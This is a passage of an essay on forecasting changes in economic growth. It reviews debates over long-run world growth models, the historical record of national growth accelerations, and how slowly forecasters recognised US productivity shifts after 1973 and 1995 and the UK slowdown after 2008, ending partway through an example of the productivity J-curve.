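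He makes a similar argument about farming, which began separately and at different times in the Middle East, China, the Americas and elsewhere. Archaeologists can estimate how each region's population changed by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, because more people generally leave more behind. Many of these estimates show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming in that region. If several regions each had one burst at a different time, their combined population would rise gradually and could look like continuous acceleration.

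Christiano was not convinced, because a process with continuous but random acceleration also produces bursts, and because researchers may have used the rise in population to date the start of intensive farming. He also doubted that radiocarbon counts are reliable when people's way of life changes, since settled farmers leave different remains from hunters. Garfinkel himself thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that these data were almost useless for settling the question.

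Christiano agreed that farming was the most plausible case for a sudden change. If the supply of grown food increases faster than the supply of found food, it has little effect on total growth while it is a small share, but it mostly determines the growth rate once it overtakes found food. For the Industrial Revolution, he saw too many competing explanations to prefer any of them, and he argued that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something made them all happen together. Garfinkel replied that the causes could have triggered one another. He mentioned Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines.

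Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about which explanation was simpler. Christiano argued that three exponentials need more parameters than one curve, and that they fit the period after 1500 badly because the growth rate kept rising. Garfinkel answered that a transition spreading from country to country need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that world population figures were rough even in the early twentieth century.

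Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, when the important question was whether it was above zero. But Garfinkel had also estimated B from population data up to 1700, getting a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of 1 but not exponential growth or a slower acceleration. Roodman accepted that growth might have come in episodes, and that they might all be over. But he said nobody had a simple theory that produces such episodes, and that Hanson's version is no more reassuring than a hyperbola, because it also ends in infinite growth if each mode is shorter and faster than the last.

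Neither side has shown that the other is wrong, because both accounts can explain the acceleration in the figures since 1500 and the earlier figures are too poor to decide between them. The case for a longer acceleration therefore rests more on Kremer's mechanism than on the curves.

### What the models would have forecast in 1700

Suppose someone in 1700 had accurate world figures, knew growth was about 0.1% a year, and had the values that later researchers estimated. The second column below shows roughly what that person would have forecast. The third shows the growth each model implies for about 2020 when fitted to the longer record.

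| Model | Forecast made in 1700 | Growth implied for about 2020 | Actual recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.1% a year for ever | 0.1% | 3.7% (output) |
| Von Foerster and Kremer, B = 1 | infinite population around 2700 | 14% on von Foerster's curve | 1% (population) |
| Hanson, three modes | a new mode around 3200, doubling every four years | 5.5% | 3.7% (output) |
| Roodman, B = 0.55 | infinite output around 3500 | over 6% | 3.7% (output) |

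In Hanson's row, the observer assumes that farming will last as many doublings as hunting did and that the next speedup will be as large as the last one. If growth in 1700 was really 0.2%, the two dates at which the curves reach infinity move to about 2200 and 2600.

All three accelerating models correctly predict that growth would rise, which Smith and Ricardo did not, but they put the change centuries too late. With B at 0.55 and no shocks, growth would have risen only from 0.10% to about 0.12% between 1700 and 1950. For planning purposes, this is the same as forecasting no change. Adding shocks widens the range of possible outcomes but doesn't help predict which century will be unusual.

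For the present, the same models err in the other direction. The fitted curves all imply that growth should be faster by now, but population growth has been falling since the 1960s and output growth has not accelerated. If Roodman's B is right but the calculation starts from recent growth of 3.7% instead of the 6% his curve implies, the date when projected output becomes infinite moves from 2047 to about 2070. Garfinkel's one-off change is the easiest to reconcile with the slowdown because it does not require growth to keep rising, but it gives no forecast of whether or when another such change will come.

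### What two transitions can support

Hanson's three modes are separated by only two transitions, one to farming and one to industry. He counts about 26 doublings of world output in all, or 13 per transition. If transitions happen at random and are equally likely during any doubling, the chance of another during the next doubling is roughly 7 or 8%. That doubling would take about 19 years at the recent pace. Because the estimate rests on only two events, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to about 25%.

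Even that range depends on the two transitions being separate events of the same kind, and on the prehistoric figures being good enough to count doublings. A smooth curve fitted to all the data gives a much narrower range of dates, but most of the early data points are rough guesses. The narrow range also assumes that the equation is correct, as did the precise date from von Foerster's formula.

The long record is still good evidence that the growth rate of total output can change, but it doesn't show when the next change will come or how large it will be. Christiano summarized what past growth implies about another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and said that it mainly led him to look at what was happening in technology.

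## Countries whose growth suddenly rose

The long record of world output contains at most two great transitions, too few to show whether such changes are predictable. But dozens of countries have gone from slow growth to fast since 1950, and economists have listed these growth accelerations and looked for anything that could have predicted them.

### What counts as an acceleration

Most later work starts from the definition that Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, proposed. For each country and year, they compared the trend growth of GDP per person over the eight years starting then with its trend over the eight years ending then. An acceleration begins if

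- growth afterwards is at least 3.5% a year,
- that is at least 2 percentage points faster than before, and
- GDP per person ends the period no lower than its earlier peak.

The last condition is meant to exclude countries that are only recovering from a war or a slump. When several years in a row qualify, the start is the year where putting a kink in the trend line gives the best fit.

"Growth Accelerations", a 2005 paper by Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik, found 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992, in 60 of the 110 countries it studied. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points in these episodes. A typical country had a 2.7% chance of starting an acceleration in any year, or about 25% in a decade. The list includes Taiwan in 1961, South Korea in 1962 and China in 1978, but also Ghana in 1965 and Chad in 1973.

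The authors call their thresholds defensible but arbitrary. With five-year periods instead of eight, they would have found 125 accelerations, and with ten-year periods only 37. The data matter as much as the thresholds. In one international dataset, growth in Chad rose by 8 percentage points in 1973, while in another it fell by 1.9. Xu (2011) repeated the exercise with updated GDP figures in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, and only 45 of the 83 episodes still qualified.

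The original list included India, with an acceleration in 1982. In *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations*, Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues (2024) applied the same definition to newer data and found no acceleration in India, although it had become one of the world's fastest-growing economies. They found two in Zimbabwe, each the result of a year or two of rapid growth after a deep slump. Their own method sets a separate threshold for each country, halfway between its average growth rate and the standard deviation of its growth. With it, they found 134 accelerations in 110 countries, including one in India from 2003 to 2019 and none in Zimbabwe.

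None of these definitions can identify an acceleration as it starts, because each requires about eight years of fast growth. The newer method also calculates each country's threshold from its whole history, including the years after the acceleration began, although the paper proposing it reports similar results with rolling windows.

### What came before the accelerations

Hausmann and colleagues looked at three kinds of event that might set off an acceleration: economic liberalisation, a change of political regime, and an unusually large rise in the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. They counted how many accelerations followed such events, and how many of the events were followed by an acceleration.

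| Event | Accelerations that came with or after it | Events that came with or before an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Change of political regime | 50.6% | 13.6% |
| Large gain in export prices | 27.5% | 5.1% |

A forecaster needs the figures in the last column. About six in seven regime changes led to no acceleration, so a change of regime is a weak sign that one is coming, even though half of all accelerations came with or after one.

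Even these percentages overstate how well the events predict accelerations. The counting rule includes any acceleration that starts between one year before the event and five years after it. At 2.7% a year, an average country has about a 17% chance of starting one in any seven-year period, whether or not an event occurs. The figure for liberalisation, 18.2%, is barely higher. The comparison is rough and may be unfair to liberalisation, because many countries opened their economies around 1990, shortly before the data end.

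The paper's regressions, which compare countries within the same year, provide somewhat more evidence that accelerations can be anticipated. Political change and export prices both raise the chance of an acceleration by more than luck would explain, and moves towards autocracy had over three times the effect of moves towards democracy. But the model gave the accelerations that occurred an average probability of only 10%, compared with 7% for country-years in general. Those probabilities were calculated on the same data used to fit the model, and a real forecast would probably do worse.

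Of the 69 accelerations with enough later data, 37 were followed by growth of at least 2% a year over roughly the next decade, while in 16 cases income per person fell. Accelerations that lasted had somewhat different origins from those that faded. Economic reform made a lasting acceleration more likely, though only 9% of liberalisations led to one. Gains in export prices were associated only with accelerations that faded.

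Peruzzi and Terzi see more of a pattern. In *Growth Acceleration Strategies*, they find that large policy changes and sharp recessions usually come before a take-off. They may well be right, but this is the same kind of evidence as the 50.6% in the table. To use it, forecasters would also need to know how many such policy changes and recessions were not followed by a take-off.

Economists disagree about which kind of reform matters. According to Gootjes and colleagues, Hausmann's team found that political reforms come before accelerations and economic reforms do not, while a later study by Richard Jong-A-Pin and Jakob de Haan found the opposite. William Easterly, who had earlier been disappointed by the results of reform, has since found that growth was good after reforms in Africa and Latin America, but he does not claim that the reforms caused it.

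### Starting and stopping

Jones and Olken (2007), in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, used the Bai-Perron break test, which others have applied to centuries of European data. They found 73 breaks in 48 of 125 countries, of which 30 were accelerations and 43 slowdowns. The test has limited power with only 40 years of data. In simulations it detected 91% of breaks twice as large as the normal variation in yearly growth, but only 24% of those half as large, so the list consists mostly of large changes.

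These swings are common. Ninety per cent of countries grew faster than the United States over some ten-year period, and 94% grew more slowly over another. The extremes were much milder only among the very richest countries. In the United States, for example, growth averaged 3.3% a year in the best decade and 1.0% in the worst.

Capital also explains a smaller share of accelerations than of collapses. In the average acceleration, growth rose by 6.8 percentage points and growth of the capital stock by 1.4 points. If capital earns a third of income, the extra capital explains 0.33 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 points, or 7% of the acceleration. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for most of the rest. Trade grew by about a quarter as a share of GDP, which suggests that countries were moving workers and machines into more productive uses. In collapses, capital explains 32% of the slowdown, and inflation usually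 rose.

So investment booms often came too late to be used to predict an acceleration. Productivity would also have given little advance warning, because it has to be calculated from output.

In *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2006) studied how long growth lasts once it has started. Across 140 countries, the length of a growth spell was most reliably related to income distribution, exports, and whether the country became more democratic during the spell. The quality of the country's institutions at the start did not seem to help.

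### How little one decade says about the next

Past growth alone is a poor basis for forecasting a country's future growth. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) found that, across countries, growth in one decade had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with growth in the next. Country characteristics such as education and political stability were much more persistent, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from one decade to the next. If these stable characteristics determined growth, growth would be stable too. The paper suggests that they may instead determine how rich a country is relative to others, while worldwide technological change drives growth in the long run.

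*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 between countries' growth rates in neighbouring decades since 1950, and close to zero between the 1970s and the 2000s. Past growth explained only 6 to 13% of the differences in growth between countries in the following decade.

The best forecast based on past growth therefore lies much closer to the world average than to the country's recent record. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In symbols,

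forecast growth = average + b × (past growth − average)

The coefficient b is the share of the gap between a country's past growth and average growth that is expected to persist. The forecast equals the country's past growth rate if b is 1 and the average rate if b is 0. Pritchett and Summers estimate b at roughly 0.3 for forecasts ten years ahead. With average growth of 2%, the forecast for a country that has been growing at 8% is 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8%.

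The slowdown occurs partly because fast growth usually reflects temporary good luck as well as lasting strengths, and the luck ends. Some of it could also occur because productivity, even in the "miracle" economies, may have grown by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and a constant increase is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

Pritchett and Summers also list 28 episodes since the 1950s in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. Seven were still under way when the data ended. Nineteen of the other 21 ended in a slowdown. The exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth rose further. The median episode lasted nine years, only one year more than the minimum their method allows, and median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year.

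The table below shows the same rule's forecasts for some famous turning points, calculated with b = 0.3 and an average of 2%. Nobody at the time had these values, so the test favors the rule.

| Country and year | Past growth a year | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1961 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| South Korea, 1962 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| China, 1978 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Japan, 1970 | 9.0% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
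| Brazil, 1980 | 5.2% | 3.0% | about 0% |

The rule that growth regresses to the mean predicts the two slowdowns much better than extending past growth does. Forecasters can use it to predict that a boom will probably end. It is almost useless for predicting the accelerations, because it never predicts that a country's growth will be far above the average unless it is already there.

### Testing forecasts on data the model has not seen

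Many researchers have looked for better predictors than past growth. The Harvard Growth Lab ranks countries by economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated their products are. According to the lab's *Southeast Asia Surging in CID's New Global Growth Projections*, this predicts growth better than any other single measure, and five times as accurately as the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index. But the lab was assessing its own measure, and a measure can be much more accurate than a weak predictor and still make large errors.

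Researchers have reported that a neural network trained on about a hundred countries explains almost 90% of the variation in growth six to ten years ahead in data held back from training. That would be a very large improvement on the 6 to 13% explained by past growth.

How the researchers held back the test data is important because overlapping periods can inflate a model's score. A country's average growth from 2000 to 2010 shares nine of its ten yearly changes with its average from 2001 to 2011. If one average is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a flexible model can score well by recognising the country and the period, an advantage it would not have when forecasting the future. A stricter test would train the model only on data available up to, say, 1990, and then compare its forecasts for the 1990s with actual growth. Even then, a good score might come mostly from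 countries whose growth hardly changed, so researchers should score the turning points separately.

### East Asia around 1960

Experts forecasting growth at the time did not pick out East Asia. William Easterly and Ross Levine later recalled that a leading development textbook of the 1960s ranked Africa's growth potential above East Asia's, and that the World Bank's chief economist listed seven African countries that could reach 7% annual growth.

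This view was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Income per person in South Korea had grown by 0.6% a year in the years before 1962. Taiwan had done better, at 3.3%, but many countries had matched that. For a while, the optimists about Africa seemed to be right. In Hausmann and colleagues' data, Ghana grew by 8.3% a year after 1965 and Nigeria by 7.3% after 1967. But income per person fell in both countries over the following decade, while South Korea and Taiwan kept growing fast into the 1990s. Someone who checked the forecasts in the early 1970s could have wrongly concluded that the optimists about Africa had been right.

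Easterly notes that every school of development economics used the success of South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore to support its favourite prescriptions, from free trade to aggressive government intervention in trade. Because the same four countries can be cited afterwards in support of opposite theories, they provide little evidence about which theory would have predicted their success.

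A forecaster could have predicted how many countries would accelerate better than which ones. In Hausmann and colleagues' data, an Asian country had about a 4% chance of starting an acceleration in any year, or roughly a one-in-three chance per decade. Someone who knew this rate in 1960 could have expected several Asian accelerations.

### China around 1978

China's rise in growth was hard to anticipate even though its leaders began market reforms in 1978, because reform was a poor predictor of faster growth in other countries and China's growth in the preceding years gave no clear signal. Estimates of that earlier growth vary widely. Hausmann and colleagues estimate 1.7% a year for the eight years up to 1978, while Pritchett and Summers, using later data, estimate 4.3% a year for 1968 to 1977.

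In 1982 China's Communist Party leaders set a target based on what they thought possible, which was to quadruple industrial and agricultural output between 1980 and 2000. This required growth of about 7.2% a year. By official figures, GDP rose more than sixfold over those twenty years, so the leaders in charge of the reforms had aimed for less growth than China achieved. However, a target is different from a forecast, since a government may set one to motivate officials, and this one came four years after the turning point.

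Forecasters later had to judge when China would slow down. In 2012 the OECD expected income per person to grow by 6.6% a year until 2030. Pritchett and Summers thought the OECD was far too confident and used regression to the mean to predict growth of 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% in the decade after that. China's economy would reach $21 trillion by 2033 on their forecast, compared with $60 trillion if growth continued at its earlier 9.7%.

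China's official figures put growth in income per person at about 5.6% a year from 2013 to 2023. The regression was off by a little over half a percentage point, while extrapolating from past growth would have been off by about four. This counts as a successful prediction because Pritchett and Summers published it beforehand. Their warning that growth tends to fall suddenly rather than gradually was less accurate, since China's slowdown was fairly gradual apart from the pandemic. The International Monetary Fund, which they criticised for assuming that growth rates persist more than they do, had forecast 6.5% a year for 2014 to 2018 and was almost exactly right.

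### The Soviet Union that was going to overtake America

In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, the best-selling one in the United States, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. He postponed the date in later editions. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its economy was still far behind.

Suppose the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one in 1961. To catch up by 1984, it had to grow about 3 percentage points faster every year. If a lead in growth usually shrinks to 30% from one decade to the next, a 3-point lead would fall to 0.9 points in the first decade and 0.27 in the second. After twenty years, the Soviet economy would have been only about 56% the size of the American one.

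Samuelson only called the outcome possible, so one failure does not prove that he put the odds too high. But Pritchett and Summers give several other examples of people expecting fast growth to continue. In the late 1980s many people expected Japan to keep outgrowing its competitors. In 1979 a World Bank report explained the Romanian economic miracle. In 1980 nobody predicted that Brazil's income per person would hardly grow for 22 years.

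In each case, people had a convincing explanation for the growth they had already seen. They attributed Japan's growth to close ties between companies and government, but after Japan stagnated, many of them decided that these ties had been a weakness.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Growth accelerated in East Asian economies when they were all still far behind the technological frontier, the level of productivity in the most advanced economies. In 1962, South Korean companies could buy machines, license designs and hire people who knew how to use them, rather than having to invent steelmaking or shipbuilding themselves. People could already see in the United States and Japan what South Korea's economy might become.

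That limits catch-up growth. If a country starts at a tenth of the frontier's income and grows at 7% a year while the frontier grows at 2%, it catches up after about 48 years. It then has nothing left to copy, so its growth must fall towards 2%. A forecaster in 1960 could have worked out roughly how far South Korea's income might rise and that its fastest growth would eventually end, but whether that growth would start was uncertain.

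Catching up should in principle be easier to foresee than a change at the frontier, because the technology already exists, the income level to catch up to is known, and other countries have done it before. Even so, experts mostly failed to name the countries or dates. I therefore doubt anyone could reliably predict the date of an acceleration at the frontier, where there is no richer country to look at and there are few earlier cases to count.

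The failure to foresee South Korea's growth is weaker evidence than it first appears that changes in growth at the technological frontier can't be foreseen. Whether a poor country starts to catch up often depends on politics, such as who wins a power struggle and how the winner uses power. Growth at the frontier depends more directly on new technology, and engineers may be able to see some of that coming.

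An acceleration could also be easier to recognise at the frontier, because growth there is steadier. Pritchett and Summers give the example of Denmark, which was already rich in 1916. Extending its average growth rate since 1890, 1.9% a year, for another 94 years would have predicted its 2010 income to within about 1%. Denmark had been growing at close to the world average, so assuming a return to the mean would have given the same prediction. When growth is this steady, even a modest lasting change should eventually be noticeable.

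Hausmann and colleagues' list of growth accelerations also includes false alarms, one of them in the United States. US growth rose from 0.9% a year before 1961 to 3.9% after it, and by 1969 this met every part of their definition. But it turned out to be a strong decade in an economy whose long-run growth stayed near 2%.

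## Recognising a productivity shift as it happens

Quarterly American figures on labour productivity, or output per hour, go back to 1947. Researchers can use them to check how quickly experts notice a change in growth when they have good statistics and modern methods. An observer with perfect records would have needed about 18 years to notice Britain's break of 1822. American economists needed about five years each to notice the changes of the 1970s and 1990s, although both were about twice as large as the British one.

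### Noise, business cycles and revisions

Statisticians report each quarter's change in productivity as an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. This multiplies errors by about four. If they overestimate hours worked by 0.5% in one quarter, productivity growth looks about 2 percentage points too low in that quarter and 2 points too high in the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, but output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier.

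Business cycles cause longer swings in productivity. In a mild downturn, firms often keep skilled workers who have too little to do, so output per hour falls. When sales recover, the same workers produce more and output per hour jumps. In 2020, output per hour rose partly because many of the people who lost their jobs had worked in restaurants and shops, where it is low.

The figures also change. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, studied 408 editions of the American data and found large revisions more than five years after first publication. In their model, late revisions, many of which come from changes in methods or definitions, account for more than half the weight in the best estimate of the trend in output per hour.

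But most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what will happen next, since a year of 3% growth could be the first of many or a lucky exception. If the error variance of their trend estimate is 100 before any figures for a given year come out, it falls to about 67 once all the releases and revisions for that year are available, and to about 26 after twelve more years of data. The margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so after those twelve years it is still about half its original size.

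The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, estimates how fast TFP would have grown without the business cycle. It first put this at 1.2% for 2010, later lowered it to 0.6%, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0%. As Goto and colleagues point out, the official figure for actual growth in 2010 had been close to 3% throughout. The CBO revised its estimates because it changed its view of how much of that growth was a recovery from recession.

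### The hidden progress of the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States. By his estimates, TFP outside farming grew by about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 2.0% in the 1920s. Private businesses produced about a third more in 1941 than in 1929 with hardly any more labour or capital. He attributes this partly to new roads and trucks, better chemical processes and the growth of industrial research.

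The Depression hid these gains. With a quarter of workers unemployed and many factories half idle, neither total output nor output per worker reflected what the economy could produce. The first official estimates of national income appeared only in 1934, and economists did not calculate TFP regularly until the 1950s. In 1938 Alvin Hansen, a leading American economist, warned of lasting stagnation, but several decades of rapid growth followed. He had expected stagnation because population growth was slowing and he saw no new industries as important as railways or cars had been.

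Field's finding depends on comparing two particular years. By 1941, war production had already begun but unemployment was still near 10%, so he had to adjust for the business cycle. Robert Gordon, a historian of American growth, credits the war itself with more of the era's progress. Economists still disagree after eighty years, so it is not surprising that Hansen missed the productivity shift.

### What forecasters believed after 1973 and 1995

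Edge, Laubach and Williams, in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2004; published in the Journal of Monetary Economics in 2007), reconstructed what forecasters believed during the two best-documented shifts. In their account, American output per hour grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5% in the 1970s, and nearly 3% again from the late 1990s. They compared forecasts published at the time with the data forecasters had when they made them.

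For the 1970s, the best record of trend growth estimates comes from the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the president. It put trend growth at 2.8% a year in 1970, then lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The slowdown had begun in the early 1970s, so the CEA took about six years to recognise its full size. Academic economists were no quicker. George Perry, a prominent economist, was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and a consensus that growth had slowed began to form only late in the decade. Until then, the recession of 1973–75 had been a simpler explanation for weak productivity.

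Most economists now date the next acceleration to about 1995. The table shows the trend growth that the CBO, the CEA and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) estimated early each year. The last two columns come from a simple learning rule.

| Year | CBO | CEA | SPF | Rule, with data available then | Rule, with data as revised by 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
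| 1996 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2003 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

In 1997, two years into the acceleration, the SPF forecasters were slightly more pessimistic than they had been in 1995. The CBO began to change its estimate in 1998, but the CEA barely changed its own until 2000.

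The early data gave little reason to be more optimistic. In January 1997 the official figures put productivity growth at 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996. Two years later, the estimate for 1996 was 2.5%. In late 1999 the government also changed how it measured GDP, which raised estimated growth for earlier years. In the later 1970s the first figures had also been too low, which made the slowdown look worse than it does in later data.

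### A rule for learning about the trend

The rule that Edge and colleagues found to match these forecasts is

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The gain, λ, is the share of each year's surprise that a forecaster treats as a change in the trend. With λ set at 0.115, a forecaster who believes the trend is 1.5% and then sees growth of 3% raises the estimate by 0.115 × 1.5 = 0.17 percentage points, to 1.67%.

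The best gain, λ, depends on the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise in growth. This ratio, φ, equals λ² ÷ (1 − λ). A gain of 0.115 corresponds to φ of about 0.015. With typical noise of 1.5 points a year, the trend would then move by about 0.18 points in a typical year. When the trend moves so little, a forecaster should treat most surprises as noise.

If growth rises permanently from 1.5% to 3%, with no noise at all, the estimated trend moves as follows.

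| Years after the rise | λ = 0.078 | λ = 0.115 | λ = 0.219 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

At the middle gain, half of the change takes nearly six years to show up in the estimate. The actual forecasts of the 1990s moved faster once they started, because the data were also revised. In January 1999 the rule gave a trend of 1.4%. Growth of 2.8% in 1999 should have raised it to about 1.6%, but the estimate rose to 1.9%, so roughly two thirds of the increase came from revisions to earlier years.

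Better data would not have solved the problem, however. With the revised figures, the rule gives a higher starting estimate, but that estimate rises only from 1.7% to 1.8% between 1995 and 1999.

A larger gain shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. With λ at 0.219 and the data available at the time, the estimated trend fell to 1.2% in 1976, rose to 1.9% in 1977 and had fallen to 0.9% by 1980. In 2004 it reached 3.2%, just before growth slowed. The forecasters' caution was therefore reasonable.

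The evidence for this rule comes from only two episodes, and the gain is uncertain. Edge and colleagues took it from an earlier study of GDP growth. In another study, the 90% interval for the gain included zero, and a gain of zero would mean that a forecaster should learn nothing from new data. Even with figures for 1948 to 2003, a test for a single break in output per hour outside farming gave a p-value of about 10%, which most researchers would not count as strong evidence of a break.

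Slow learning may also explain why interest rates gave little warning. In Edge and colleagues' model, if everyone immediately recognises a lasting acceleration, interest rates jump and investment and employment fall. If people learn gradually, investment and employment boom while long-term rates rise slowly, as happened in the late 1990s. If lenders learn no faster than professional forecasters, interest rates cannot signal the change earlier than forecasts do.

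### Greenspan's early judgement

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, recognised the acceleration early. In September 1996 several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates because they feared that low unemployment would push up inflation. Greenspan argued that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed and that the economy could therefore grow faster without causing it.

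He relied partly on an accounting relationship. If firms' profit margins stay the same, prices rise by roughly the growth in hourly pay minus the growth in output per hour. If pay rises by 3.5% and prices by 1.5%, productivity must be growing by about 2% unless margins are shrinking. In 1996 pay was rising, inflation was low and profits were healthy, which did not fit with productivity growth below 1%.

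Greenspan also noted that firms kept ordering more computers and other high-tech equipment, which they were unlikely to do if the equipment was not paying off. He then had the Fed's staff break down the productivity figures by industry. According to these figures, output per hour in many service businesses had been falling for years even though the businesses were profitable. He thought this was much more likely to be a measurement error than a real decline.

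Later revisions supported Greenspan's view in 1996 that productivity was growing faster than reported, but one success does not show how often such reasoning would be wrong. The low inflation and high profits he cited were also present in the 2010s, when productivity growth was weak. His evidence was also better suited to detecting faster growth than to showing that it would last.

### Models that use more information

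James Kahn and Robert Rich, economists who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, built a formal model that also uses data other than productivity. According to growth theory, output per hour, hourly pay and consumption should all grow at the same rate in the long run. Each fluctuates for its own reasons, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to last.

In their regime-switching model, the trend has only two growth rates, one high and one low, and occasionally switches between them. The model gives the probability that the economy is currently in the high-growth regime. Edge and colleagues report that an early version yielded strong evidence for two distinct rates.

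Suppose the two rates are 3% and 1.5%, yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the initial probability of the high regime is 10%, and no further switches occur. Each year of 3% growth is 1.65 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one, so it takes five such years to raise the probability above one half, to 57%. With three series whose noise is independent, each year multiplies the odds by 4.5, and two years raise the probability to 69%. In reality the gain is smaller because a boom can raise all three series at once, so their noise is not independent.

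In 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that their method could detect changes in the trend of productivity growth within a year or two. They also concluded that the trend was still strong despite some weak recent data. But growth had already slowed. The economist John Fernald later dated the slowdown to about 2004, several years before the financial crisis.

Other forecasters also missed it. The SPF's average estimate of trend growth was 2.6% in early 2004, the highest in the ten years that Edge and colleagues examined, but actual growth from 2007 to 2019 averaged only 1.5%. The recession that began in late 2007 made the slowdown harder to see. Output per hour jumped in 2009 and 2010, when firms cut jobs faster than output, and afterwards many economists blamed weak growth on the crisis.

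Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, in *Following the Trend*, also place the start of the American slowdown before the recession. They say their model, which combines many economic series, can detect such shifts promptly and reliably with the data available at the time. But they developed it in 2014, after the slowdown had happened. Kahn and Rich's model also performed well on past shifts but missed the next one. Goto and colleagues found that their real-time estimates lagged behind turning points, most clearly around 2001.

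### Britain after 2008

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's forecasts since 2010. For years it kept predicting that growth in output per hour would soon return to about 2% a year, but growth never did so for long. In November 2017 the OBR cut its forecasts by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, and in November 2025 it lowered its medium-term forecast again, to 1.0%.

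Crafts and Mills (2019), in *Is the UK Productivity Slowdown Unprecedented?*, estimate that output per hour had a trend growth rate of 2.3% a year before the crisis. From 2008 to 2018 it grew by an average of 0.25% a year, and by 2018 it was 19.7% below the old trend. In the previous 250 years, the largest shortfall ten years into a slowdown was 10.9%, after 1971. Their estimate of the old trend may be somewhat too high, because they fitted their smoothing filter to data that ended in 2007, at the top of a boom.

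The American learning rule would have adjusted sooner than the OBR did. If the starting estimate is 2.3% and growth is 0.25% every year, the rule gives a trend of 1.4% after five years and 0.9% after ten. The OBR still expected close to 2% after five years, and came near the rule's estimate only after ten.

The OBR had a reasonable argument for waiting, because productivity had recovered after earlier British recessions and the damage to banks looked temporary. The shortfall ten years after 1929 had been only 5.3%. Crafts and Mills suggest that this time a banking crisis coincided with a fading boom in computers and communications and uncertainty about Brexit. By their calculation, the fading technology boom alone lowered output per hour in 2018 by about 8.5%. If that is right, repairing the banks could not have brought back the old growth rate. But they call their explanation a conjecture,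 and it came eleven years after the slowdown began.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

New technology is a poor guide to when productivity will rise. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour was growing about half as fast as in the early 1960s. This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox.

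One explanation for the delay in productivity gains from computers was that they were still a small part of firms' equipment. Another, from the economic historian Paul David, was that firms had to reorganise first, as they had with electricity. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories gained most from electricity only in the 1920s, because their owners had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine with ones where each machine had its own motor.

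Productivity growth did rise about eight years after Solow's remark, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade. An investor who expected computers to raise growth permanently would therefore have been disappointed.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call their model of this delay the productivity J-curve. To use a new technology well, a firm must invest in training people, collecting data and redesigning its work. National accounts mostly leave out this investment because the firm does not buy or sell anything that statisticians can count.

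Suppose that 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm then assigns five of them to redesigning its work.

| | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| During the redesign | 95 | 100 |
| Afterwards, with a 10% better process | 110 | 110 |

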